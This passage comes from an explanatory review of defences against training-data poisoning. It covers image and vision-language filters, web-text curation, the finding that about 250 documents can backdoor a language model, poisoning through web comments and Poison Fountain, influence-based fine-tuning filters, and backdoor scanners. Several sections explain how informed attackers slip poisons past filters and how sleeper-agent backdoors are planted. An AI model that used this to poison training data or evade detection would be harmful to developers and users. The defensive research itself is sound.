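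Hiding from the filter greatly weakened two of the three attacks, but weakened Text-Guided Backdoor little or not at all. With two alternative wordings, the filter's recall fell from 100% to 12.7%, while the attack remained at least as strong without a filter. After filtering, it succeeded 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for the original version. With eight wordings, average success was 28.8% after filtering and 11.5% without it, though these results varied greatly between training runs.

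An informed attacker also reversed Dey and Islam's ranking of filters. When the attacker targeted their best filter, that filter found 1.4% of the poisons, while a cruder filter that had done worse in every earlier comparison found 58.5%.

### When there is little poison, or none

Choosing how much data to delete automatically helped against BadCLIP++ when 20% of the training set was poisoned. TraceGuard deleted 20.07% of the data, including every poison, and attack success fell to 4.0%, compared with 97.6% when a fixed 5% was deleted. But against Concept-Guided Backdoor, TraceGuard removed all the poisons at a poison rate of 10% and only 3.4% of them at 20%.

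In the main experiment, TraceGuard found every BadCLIP++ poison at a poison rate of about 0.3%. In a later test on resampled data, it found none at any of the four rates tested between 0% and 5%, although it deleted 10% of the data each time. Recall may therefore depend heavily on the clean examples around the poisons. Recall also depends on the model that supplies the measurements, and was 1% on BadCLIP++ with one other version of CLIP.

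Li and colleagues also ran the filter on unpoisoned data. It deleted 5% to 10% of the examples when the data came from a single source and 20% when the data mixed four sources. In the mixture, it deleted 41.4% of the examples from one collection of web images and 5.7% of those from another source. It had deleted only 5% of the web collection when that collection was filtered alone.

TraceGuard's rules always delete something, so its estimate of how much to remove assumes that something should be removed. If no cut has enough contrast, the method still starts by selecting the top 1%, and it deletes that selection unless an alternative replaces it.

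### A million examples and 250 poisons

In the first section's example, with 100 poisons among 10,000 examples, about three-quarters of the deleted examples were clean. That share is far higher when poisons are rarer. Suppose a corpus of a million examples contains 250 poisons, and TraceGuard's average rates apply:

- poisons deleted: 0.984 × 250 = 246
- clean examples deleted: 0.054 × 999,750 ≈ 54,000
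- share of deletions that are poison: 246 / 54,246 ≈ 0.45%

The filter deletes about 220 clean examples for every poison, so someone whose data it deletes is almost certainly innocent. If 100,000 of the million examples were poisons, about two-thirds of the deletions would be correct at the same two rates. With 250 poisons, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.025% for even half of the deletions to be correct.

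The method in *SAGE*, which relies on a few verified examples, did much better on this measure. In tests of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, it found at least 96% of the poisons, and nearly half or more of the images it deleted were poisons. But the poison rate in those tests was 40 times that in the illustration.

The calculation assumes that the averages carry over to a larger corpus with a very low poison rate, but the BadCLIP++ results give reason to doubt this. Even if they do carry over, four poisoned examples remain. Whether four are enough depends on the attack, and the next section describes how few documents can plant a backdoor in a language model. Losing 5% of a large corpus may be acceptable if the loss is spread evenly, but in the mixed corpus it fell mainly on two of the four sources.

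### Other ways to set the cut

ASSET, an earlier filter for image data, sets its cut by modelling the clean examples. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, assume that the defender has about 1,000 trusted images, which don't need labels, and that at most half the training set is poisoned. They train a detector network with two opposing goals:

1. Lower a loss on the trusted images.
2. Raise a loss on the most suspicious images in each batch of training data, which a second, smaller network selects.

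The first step largely cancels the effect of the second on clean images, because they resemble the trusted ones, but the poisons end up with high losses. ASSET then sets aside the half of the training set with the highest losses, fits a bell curve to the losses of the rest, and deletes every example whose loss is far too high for that curve. The lower half should be almost free of poisons, so they can't easily shift the estimate of what is normal the way they did with several earlier filters. Unlike TraceGuard's rules, ASSET's rule doesn't require a minimum number of deletions.

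In tests of seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET had a mean recall of 95.8% and a mean false positive rate of 1.5%. After filtering, every attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The hardest attack used 25 poisons, or 0.05% of the training set. ASSET found 23 of them and deleted about 170 clean images. In a further test on two simple attacks, with poison rates from 0.05% to 50%, it never missed more than 17 poisons.

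At its average rates, ASSET would delete about 240 of the 250 poisons in the million-example corpus, along with 15,000 clean examples. That is far fewer clean examples than TraceGuard's 54,000, but they would still make up over 98% of ASSET's deletions. The two filters' averages come from different data and attacks, so they don't show which filter is better. Pan and colleagues left out attacks on CLIP-style training, and Li and colleagues did not include ASSET in their comparison.

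ASSET is also less effective against informed attackers. When the attacker knew its design and had the trusted images, recall fell to between 36% and 98%, and one attack still succeeded 58% of the time after filtering. Recall stayed above 83%, and no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time, when the attacker did not know which network architectures the defender used.

BYE, a newer filter for vision-language models, needs a model already trained on the suspect data but no trusted examples. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, found that a visible trigger draws most of such a model's attention to one small part of the image. BYE measures how widely the attention is spread, fits two bell curves to the results and deletes the group with the narrower focus. At a poison rate of 10%, it found 80% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples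 across four datasets and two models, and at least 92% of the examples it deleted were poisoned. Deleting 20% of the data at random, about twice as much as BYE deleted, barely affected most of the attacks.

BYE's way of setting the cutoff may work less well when poisons are rare. Pan and colleagues considered fitting two bell curves for ASSET, but found that with few poisons the curves tend to divide the clean examples between them. The filter would then delete many clean examples and could leave the poisons in place.

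## Filtering web text before pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Before training starts, developers delete the great majority of the web text they have collected. They delete text they judge to be low quality, which may not remove poisoned text.

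### Curation for quality

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model of the same name, documents one such pipeline in detail. The developers started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took these steps:

1. Extraction. A program strips out each page's code and keeps the text.
2. Rules. The developers deleted pages from blocklisted addresses, documents that were too short or too long, and documents with too many symbols, too much repetition or common spam phrases.
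3. Language check. A small classifier kept only documents in English. Together with the rules, this cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion.
4. Deduplication. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. A last pass cut passages that appeared in many places, leaving 9.7 billion.
5. Quality classifier. A second classifier scored each document. The developers then took more text from the high-scoring groups and less from the others.

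About 3.15 billion web documents, or one in 80, reached the final mix. Commercial developers also curate and deduplicate web text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens of curated data.

Several of the rules are outlier tests that delete documents whose length or share of symbols is outside a fixed range. The attacker's documents can't shift a fixed range, whereas they could distort the filters in earlier sections, which estimated what was normal from poisoned data. But many of these tools are public, so an attacker can see what they accept.

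The quality classifier's score is the reverse of a suspicion score, because a high score is a reason to keep a document. The Olmo developers trained the classifier to tell ordinary web pages from instruction data, plain-language explanations and chatbot conversations, so it measures how much a document resembles a helpful answer. A poisoned document that resembles one may pass the filter, and could even appear several times in the training data, because the developers repeat some high-scoring text.

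The designers of these pipelines judged each step by how well the resulting models did on benchmarks. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) justifies its deduplication and its rules this way. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared two extraction tools with similar benchmark results and chose the one that ran eight times faster. Benchmark scores and speed are sensible criteria for building a better model, but they don't measure how much poison gets through.

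### A backdoor from 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents a simple backdoor needs. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

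The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. A second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, gave the same result at poison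 rates from 0.1% to 5%. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

These were harmless behaviours in fairly small models. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether either backdoor survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so 250 is the number that must survive curation, and an attacker would have to publish more.

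### What removing a fixed share achieves

If the count decides whether an attack works, adding clean text is no protection, and a filter's success depends on how many poisons it leaves behind. Suppose the attack fails whenever at most 100 poisons remain. Against an attacker who adds N poisons, the filter then needs a recall of at least

1 − 100/N

To leave only 100 poisons, a filter must remove 60% of 250, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. A filter with 90% recall would stop an attacker who added 250, because only 25 would remain. If the attacker added 2,500, the same filter would leave 250, enough for the backdoor to work in every model tested. Removing a fixed share of poisons makes the attacker produce more documents, here ten times as many, but doesn't set a limit on the damage.

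The base-rate problem from the previous section is more extreme here. At a false positive rate of 5%, a filter would delete 13 billion clean tokens from the largest model's training data to catch at most 420,000 poisoned ones.

Poison that only makes a model worse in general follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the tokens used to pretrain small language models, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It was roughly

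C · εᵃ

where C and the exponent a depended on the model's size and how long it had trained. If a filter removes a share r of this kind of poison, the damage is multiplied by (1 − r)ᵃ. With a recall of 90%, it falls by a factor of ten if a = 1, and by a factor of about three if a = 0.5. So an imperfect filter reduces this damage steadily, whereas against a backdoor it may achieve either everything or very little.

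Halder and colleagues also propose an explanation for these exponents that bears on filtering. In their model, rare clean examples carry useful information, and the learner caps each example's influence at some level τ. Lowering the cap loses more of that information, which causes an error proportional to 1/τ^β, while raising it gives the poisons more influence, which causes an error proportional to ε · τ^γ. Here β and γ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the attack. With the best cap, the total error is proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)), and the damage is proportional to the square of that, ε^(2β/(β+γ)). If β = γ = 1, the damage is proportional to ε, which for small ε is far more than the ε² expected if the loss changed smoothly with ε. In this model, a little poison does more harm because the cap must be high enough for the learner to use the rare examples. It is still a hypothesis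 that the same mechanism explains the results for language models.

### From a web comment to a training set

An attacker who doesn't own any popular website might still post comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such comments would end up in training data. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

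- Of 181,857 pages sampled from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments.
- The researchers replaced comments in stored copies of such pages with simulated poison, and 71.9% of the poisons came through text extraction.
- Of the pages whose poison came through, 5.5% passed the filters developed for Olmo 3. The rules kept 28.8% of them, the language check kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Deduplication made no difference.

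The overall estimate is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

The same filters kept 7.2% of pages with their natural comments. As a defence against poison, curation therefore had a recall of 94.5% but a false positive rate of 92.8%. If 1% of these pages had been poisoned before filtering, about 0.8% would have been poisoned afterwards. Graf and colleagues conclude that swapping in the poison made no significant difference to a page's chance of being kept. The filters are applied to whole documents, and the average poison was only about 38 words long.

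Curation still makes an attack take more work. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which the researchers consider feasible with automated posting. This may overstate the threat, because they looked only for comments in the stored pages and couldn't see whether a site blocks bots. Their count of comment platforms also suggests that fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accept posts without an account. The estimate covers only one set of filters.

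Advertisements, another way to place text on other people's pages, did not work. The researchers found over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, but none contained a text advertisement, because browsers load the advertisements separately. Extraction therefore blocks this route completely as a side effect.

### What rewriting removes

Besides filtering web text, some developers have a language model rewrite it in better prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, using at least 250 documents of each kind that had already passed the filters. They asked a small OpenAI model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia, then checked what poison remained.

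| Poison | Survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
| Claim that one product is better than another | 65.3% |

In the third case, 70% of documents still contained the harmful answer, but the trigger was usually gone, so a model could no longer learn the backdoor from most of them.

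Rewriting removed nearly everything that looked strange, and it would probably also have worked against the poisons that Souly and colleagues used, since they too contained gibberish. But a false claim in ordinary prose contains nothing strange to remove, and a faithful paraphrase would repeat it.

### Poison Fountain and crawler traps

Some opponents of AI now openly try to spoil training data. Poison Fountain, a service that drew press attention in January 2026, generates faulty code and text that website owners can feed to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Futurism reported that its makers want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", and that it was unclear whether AI companies could easily filter out the material. Crawler traps, also called tarpits, instead tie up crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages.

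Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested how public curation pipelines handle this material. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, about half of them code. Three people checked a sample of 322 and found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the texts. Much of the code used real software functions incorrectly or had broken logic, and many of the texts stated invented facts.

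The researchers then ran the code through the filters of StarCoder2, an open model for writing programs. The filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Of the checked samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, only slightly less than before filtering. The filters check whether code has the form of a normal program, and 99.7% of Poison Fountain's code was valid in that sense. Code can be valid in this sense and still be wrong, for example by returning the smaller of two numbers when it should return the larger.

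The results for text varied much more. The table shows the share that three public pipelines kept. Nepenthes and Iocaine are crawler traps.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes | 5.6–6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

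The FineWeb and C4 filters kept a larger share of Poison Fountain's text than of ordinary web pages, partly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. The DataComp-LM filter removed nearly all of the poison, but also nearly all of the genuine text. Most of the removals came from a single rule about surface form. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, and the rule removed real documentation even more often.

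The crawler traps were less successful at getting pages past the filters. Iocaine's pages have no article text, so most of them failed the basic quality rules. Nepenthes generates text with realistic word frequencies but no overall meaning, and each pipeline removed most of the Nepenthes pages at some stage.

Used alone, the DataComp-LM quality classifier did worst, keeping 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text compared with 11.2% of genuine English web pages. If Poison Fountain's text made up 1% of a mix with such pages, filtering with this classifier alone would raise that share to about 3.7%. Text written like a clear technical explanation is close to what such classifiers learn to score highly.

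Zhang and colleagues also tried three published sets of poisons that had been shown to affect models. One targets a film-review classifier, one a code-completion program, and one a chatbot's safety training. The share of each set that survived filtering was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share for its clean counterpart, and in some tests it was higher.

### False text can look more normal than true text

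Earlier filters failed because attackers grouped their poisons together or kept them close to the clean data. Poison Fountain doesn't appear to need either method. Its text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb's real web text, so a filter that deleted the documents with the highest perplexity would delete real pages first. These filters measure form, and a false sentence can have the same form as a true one, so fluent but false text is not an outlier to them.

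A defender would have to check whether the content is correct, which is much harder. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as the human checkers. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the humans' agreement with one another was 0.92. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to run them on billions of documents.

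### Does the surviving text do harm?

Poison that survives curation can still be harmless. Zhang and colleagues trained no models on the output of these tools, so they didn't measure whether the surviving poison does harm. The 250-document result doesn't apply directly to Poison Fountain, because those documents all taught the same response to the same phrase, while Poison Fountain's errors are varied and have no common trigger. These errors are more like the random corruption that Halder and colleagues studied, where the damage depends on the poison's share of the data.

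So far that share appears to be tiny. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three such sites, and only 14 of them came from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. The researchers also searched more than 443 million documents that had entered the FineWeb dataset from two earlier crawls, and found one page from a crawler trap.

Later training may also undo some of the effect. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company or product over a rival. In the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of tokens raised the preference for the favoured company or product from 52.5% to 63.7%, and poisoning 0.1% raised it to 71.5%. After training on clean examples of how an assistant should answer, these two poisoned models were only 2 to 3 points above an unpoisoned one. Larger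 models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a worse result for the defender. Some of the backdoors they planted during pretraining survived several stages of clean training, and the effect was stronger in larger models. At very low poison rates, the backdoor appeared on only about 1% of prompts, even when each prompt was tried many times. Clean examples seldom contain a backdoor's trigger and so rarely correct the response, which may explain why the two studies differ. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would need nearly perfect recall, and that poisons in ordinary prose leave an anomaly filter little to detect.

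These curation tests all used public pipelines. AI companies may have private filters that check facts, run code or block known sources of poison, and neither HalfLife nor the study of anti-AI tools could test those filters. The results show that ordinary quality filtering is not enough, but they don't show how much poison reaches the leading commercial models.

### Judging text by its source

A developer who can't recognise poison by its text can filter it by source instead. Zhang and colleagues found all three of the captured sites through public Reddit posts, so a developer could have blocked them without examining their documents. This works only for disclosed sources, and any website owner can choose to pass on Poison Fountain's material.

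Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from a page's main text during extraction, then deleting them or filtering them more strictly. A developer could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. These measures would also affect many genuine comments. As with reweighting in general, a lower weight may not stop a backdoor. Nobody has yet tested these measures against an informed attacker.

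For code, Zhang and colleagues recommend checking that the functions a program calls exist and that the program behaves as described. These checks would catch some of Poison Fountain's errors, and they are more practical on the much smaller datasets used for fine-tuning.

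## Filtering fine-tuning data for language models

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a language model on a much smaller dataset to teach it a task, such as summarising documents or following instructions. With fewer examples, they can examine each one closely. At one second per example, a judge model would take about eight hours to check 30,000 fine-tuning examples, but about 300 years to check the 9.7 billion web documents that remained after Olmo 3's developers removed duplicates.

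Poisons can also make up a larger share of a fine-tuning set, because it is smaller than a pretraining corpus. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor during pretraining were a tiny fraction of the text, but 250 examples are 2.5% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000. A filter that caught all 250 with a false positive rate of 5% would delete only about two clean examples for every poison.

The small size of fine-tuning datasets also helps the attacker, because each example has a larger effect on the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers often rely on crowdsourcing or open-source contributors for instruction data, and these sources are hard to vet. The consequences can be serious for coding agents, which write and run programs. In the Microsoft report *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned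 datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs code on someone else's machine.

### Estimating an example's influence

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model with and without it, as the "reject on negative impact" test did for spam. At 18 minutes per training run, testing 10,000 examples this way would take about four months. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model. Chhabra and colleagues simplified it to look only for unusual gradients, but the full version also measures how each example affects the loss on a trusted one:

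I = −gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the training example's loss, gₜ is the gradient of the trusted example's loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If I is positive, giving the training example more weight would raise the loss on the trusted example, and deleting the training example from a set of n would lower that loss by about I/n.

In the regression example with the poison (10, −10), H is a single number, (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 100)/5 = 26. Suppose the trusted example is (1, 1), whose gradient is −1.54. The poison's gradient is +46.2, so its influence is 1.54 × 46.2/26 = 2.7. The clean point (4, 4) has a gradient of −24.6 and an influence of −1.5, so it helps the model.

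The formula predicts that deleting the poison would lower the trusted loss by 2.7/5 = 0.55, but retraining without it lowers the loss by 1.18. The formula still ranks the poison first, but its estimate is too small because it assumes that deleting one example changes the model only slightly, and this poison has high leverage.

Researchers approximate H⁻¹ for language models. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) does this for models with billions of parameters to find training examples that promote toxic output. It keeps these examples but penalises the model for learning from them, much as Guo and colleagues did with negative weights.

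### Poisoned summaries

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, used influence to filter data for text summarisation. They fine-tuned nine language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on six datasets of news, encyclopedia-style articles and scientific papers. In the main detection tests, the fine-tuning sets had 5,000 to 30,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

Each example was a document with a summary. The poisoned examples had altered summaries that either expressed the opposite sentiment to the document, contained toxic language, stated a false fact, or portrayed a demographic group in a skewed way. None of the poisoned examples used a trigger, so the poisoned models misbehaved on ordinary documents.

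The first stage of the filter (steps 1 to 3) selects influential examples, and the second (step 4) checks their content:

1. Fine-tune a model on the suspect data.
2. Estimate each example's influence on the loss for 1,000 clean documents, and average the results.
3. Select the 20% of examples with the largest average influence, ignoring its sign.
4. Check the content of the selected examples, and flag any that fails at least one check.

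The filter has one content check for each kind of poison. One check uses a sentiment classifier to rate the document and the summary, and flags the pair if one is positive and the other negative. Another uses a model to score whether the document supports the facts in the summary.

The second stage is necessary because influential examples can be clean. In the regression example, the helpful point (4, 4) has the second-largest influence, after the poison. The first stage selects 2,000 of 10,000 examples, so if only 1,000 are poisoned, at least half of those selected must be clean.

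The table averages the results over the nine models. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisons.

| Kind of poison | Share of poisons in the top 20% | Reported precision | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sentiment | 83% | 93% | 90% |
| Toxic language | 79% | 94% | 91% |
| False fact | 77% | 90% | 88% |
| Skewed portrayal | 74% | 88% | 86% |

Influence was clearly informative, since a random 20% of the examples would have contained only about 20% of the poisons. But the recall figures are too high for a two-stage filter. The content checks cover only the top 20% by influence, so the filter can't find more poisons than that group contains. The reported recall may count only the poisons that reached the content checks, in which case the filter as a whole found about 70% of the poisons.

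The filter also has an advantage because Thota and Nilizadeh chose both the kinds of poison and the checks. They say that new attacks may need new checks. A summary that subtly promoted a product, for example, might have a large influence and still pass all four checks.

### When the attacker spreads out the influence

The filter relies on the assumption that effective poisons have unusually high influence. Thota and Nilizadeh tested this assumption with an informed attacker, who used equal numbers of poisons with high, medium and low influence. Reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, and precision from 89.2% to 84.6%. Combining several kinds of poison in one dataset weakened the filter less, with a recall of 85.9%.

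The true recall against the spread-out poisons may be much lower than 73.8%. If only the high-influence third reached the content checks, the filter would have found about a quarter of all the poisons.

This attack is also a problem for defenders who have no clean documents. Thota and Nilizadeh suggest that such defenders treat low-influence examples as clean and use them as the trusted set. But calculating influence already requires a trusted set, and a third of the poisons in this attack would have low influence, so some could end up in the trusted set. In a case described in an earlier section, a single bad trusted example was enough to reverse the learned weights.

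### Deleting or unlearning

Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient-ascent unlearning on the flagged examples rather than simply deleting them and retraining. They continued training the existing model to raise its loss on those examples, in up to 50 small steps, and stopped if the quality of its ordinary summaries fell too far. By their measure, this removed 85.3% of the poisoned behaviour with almost no loss of quality.

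Retraining from scratch without the poisons removed their effect completely. On average, retraining took 18 minutes and unlearning took 14, not counting the time to estimate influence, which both methods require. But for the larger models, retraining took several hours and unlearning about eight minutes. Retraining therefore seems the better choice when the developer has the resources for it.

### What a test of the whole model adds

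A developer can also test the trained model for signs of poisoning, without trying to identify individual poisons. Thota and Nilizadeh used the fact that summarisation models rely heavily on a document's opening sentences. They found that poisoning makes this reliance more fragile. Their test makes small changes to the opening sentences, such as typing errors, synonyms or a different order, and measures how much more often the summary leaves those sentences out:

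sensitivity = (share left out after the changes − share left out before) / share left out before

Suppose a model leaves out 10% of opening sentences from unchanged documents. If the share rises to 40% after the changes, the model's sensitivity is 3, the average for clean models. If the share rises to 95%, its sensitivity is 8.5, the average for poisoned models in the standard attack. The researchers set the threshold at 7.5, three standard deviations above the clean average. The test flagged all the poisoned models and no clean ones.

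The test also flagged every model poisoned by the attacker who spread out the influence, even though the data filter had missed many of the poisons. The average sensitivity was 8.1, still above the threshold. The small drop from 8.5 suggests that spreading out the influence did not weaken the poisons much. A defender could therefore use the test to detect a problem with the dataset, then inspect it more closely or replace it.

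The margin was small, however, and sensitivity rose with the poison rate. A model trained on far fewer poisons, for example because a filter had removed most of them, might score below 7.5. The test is also specific to summarisation, so other tasks would need their own tests. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit for instruction-following models in which the planted behaviour affects one kind of task and doesn't need a trigger.

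### Word counts and model judges

A defender may not need influence estimates if the poisons contain an obvious trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two simpler filters on a dataset whose poisons contained a rare, made-up trigger word.

The first filter divides the number of times each word occurs in the suspect dataset by the number of times it occurs in a reference dataset. It treats a reference count of zero as 1 to avoid dividing by zero, so a trigger that occurs 500 times in the suspect data and never in the reference data has a ratio of 500. A common word that occurs 50,000 times in the suspect data and 48,000 times in the reference data has a ratio of about 1. The filter removes examples that contain words with very high ratios.

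The second filter uses a language model as a judge. The judge first lists suspicious themes in a sample of 1,000 examples, then removes matching examples from the whole dataset. Because it looks for themes across many examples, it can detect a repeated word that might seem harmless in any one of them.

Both filters removed every example that contained the trigger. The word-frequency filter removed none of the clean examples, and the judge removed 6%. The clean examples that the judge removed contained objectionable answers, so a developer might have wanted to remove them anyway. On a separate clean dataset, the false positive rates were 3.6% for the word-frequency filter and 7.8% for the judge.

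The word-frequency filter works only if the poisoned examples contain an unusual word. In another control test, it found none of the poisoned examples, while a judge given a description of how the attack worked found them all and removed no clean examples. A real defender would seldom have such a description.

For one kind of covert poison, the main filters Draganov and colleagues tested flagged under 6% of the examples, and the preference the attacker had planted survived.

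### Records of origin and tests after training

Draganov and colleagues recommend that developers combine checks on the dataset with audits of the trained model and records of where the data came from, known as provenance. Provenance records are useful even when the poisoned examples look normal. A developer who finds one poisoned example can use the records to find the other examples from the same contributor and remove or recheck them all.

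Records of where examples came from are more practical for fine-tuning data than for web text because a fine-tuning set usually has fewer sources. With ten sources and training runs of 18 minutes, a developer could retrain the model without each source in turn in about three hours. If a strange behaviour disappeared when one source was left out, that source would be the most likely cause. This method only works if the developer has already noticed the behaviour. The records also don't help much if an attacker has compromised a source that the developer trusts.

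Tests after training can look for a trigger without access to the training data. Microsoft described a scanner for this purpose in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It relies on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisons especially strongly. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then ranks short pieces of that text as possible triggers. It looks for three signs:

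- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt.
- The trigger makes the model's output much more predictable.
- Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner may not need to find the exact phrase.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with and without planted backdoors, and reports that it was effective and had few false positives. The scanner needs access to the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Thota and Nilizadeh's poisoned summarisation models have no trigger for it to find. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

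Developers who start from someone else's model have another reason to test it, because an attacker can plant a backdoor without using any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons could give a capable AI agent a backdoor, making it a "sleeper agent". No data filter could prevent this, since there are no poisoned examples to remove. However, Microsoft found that leading AI agents could detect the unusual changes to the model's weights.

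## What is lost when genuine rare examples are removed

Many of the filters described so far deleted more clean examples than poisons. Losing ordinary clean examples matters little, because the training set contains many others like them. But filters flag unusual examples, so the clean ones they delete may have few substitutes.

Suppose a training set of 10,000 emails contains 100 poisoned emails and 100 genuine emails in a language that few customers use. A filter gives all 200 higher outlier scores than the other 9,800, and the two groups are evenly mixed in the ranking.

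| Share deleted | Poisons deleted | Rare emails deleted | Ordinary emails deleted | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | about 50 | about 50 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Top 2% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Top 5% | 100 | 100 | 300 | 4.0% |

Deleting the top 2% removes every email in the rare language, even though the filter has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of only 1%. Average accuracy would barely reflect this loss, falling by at most 1 percentage point if one future email in 100 is in that language and the model misclassifies all of them.

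No threshold can solve the problem, because the score contains no information about which of the 200 emails are poisons. The defender needs other evidence, such as a record of where each email came from.

### Small groups that look like poison

Real data can come close to this even mixture, as Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues found in *Like Oil and Water* (2025). One of their datasets, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images of land birds and water birds. Most appear against a matching background, so a network can learn to classify them by background. It then has trouble with the smallest group, water birds on land. The network also has trouble with a land bird on land that an attacker has labelled "water bird", because that label contradicts the background too.

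The researchers first tested methods that try to help small groups without knowing which examples belong to them. One of these, Just Train Twice, trains a first model, then trains a second one on a dataset that repeats the examples the first model got wrong. In three attacks on Waterbirds, it selected 98% to 100% of the poisons for repetition, along with 95% to 96% of the water birds on land (the smallest group), 35% to 39% of the land birds on water (a group more than three times as large), and only about 5% of the images in the common groups. Repeating the poisons strengthened the attacks. In one case, the attack success rate rose from 0% to over 97%.

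A filter that deleted the same examples would remove nearly all of the smallest group along with the poisons. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found this kind of harm with existing defences, including EPIC, which drops examples with isolated gradients. In one comparison, accuracy on the worst-off group was 41% when the defence removed the minority examples from the training set, compared with 55% when they were kept.

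Combining a defence with a method for helping small groups did not resolve the conflict. When the defence was strict enough to stop the attack, it deleted so many minority examples that the method for helping small groups no longer worked. That method amplified the remaining poisons when the defence was more lenient. Under certain assumptions, loss-based scores provably cannot distinguish poisons from genuine minority examples.

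Waterbirds may be a harder case than most because its rare images contradict a shortcut that works for the rest of the data, which makes them look mislabelled. A rare group that is merely unfamiliar might be easier to tell apart from poisons.

### Why a single rare example can matter

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argued that a model often has to memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible. He observed that many datasets have a long tail, in which many rare types of example together make up a large share of the data. The main obstacle to accuracy is then the small number of training examples of each rare type, rather than wrong labels.

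Suppose there are 2,000 rare types, each making up one in 10,000 of all data. In a training set of 10,000 examples, about 37% of these types will by chance not appear at all, and another 37%, or about 740 types, will appear exactly once. If a filter deletes all of those single examples, it removes about 7.4% of the training set, and the model loses its only examples of types that make up about 7.4% of future data.

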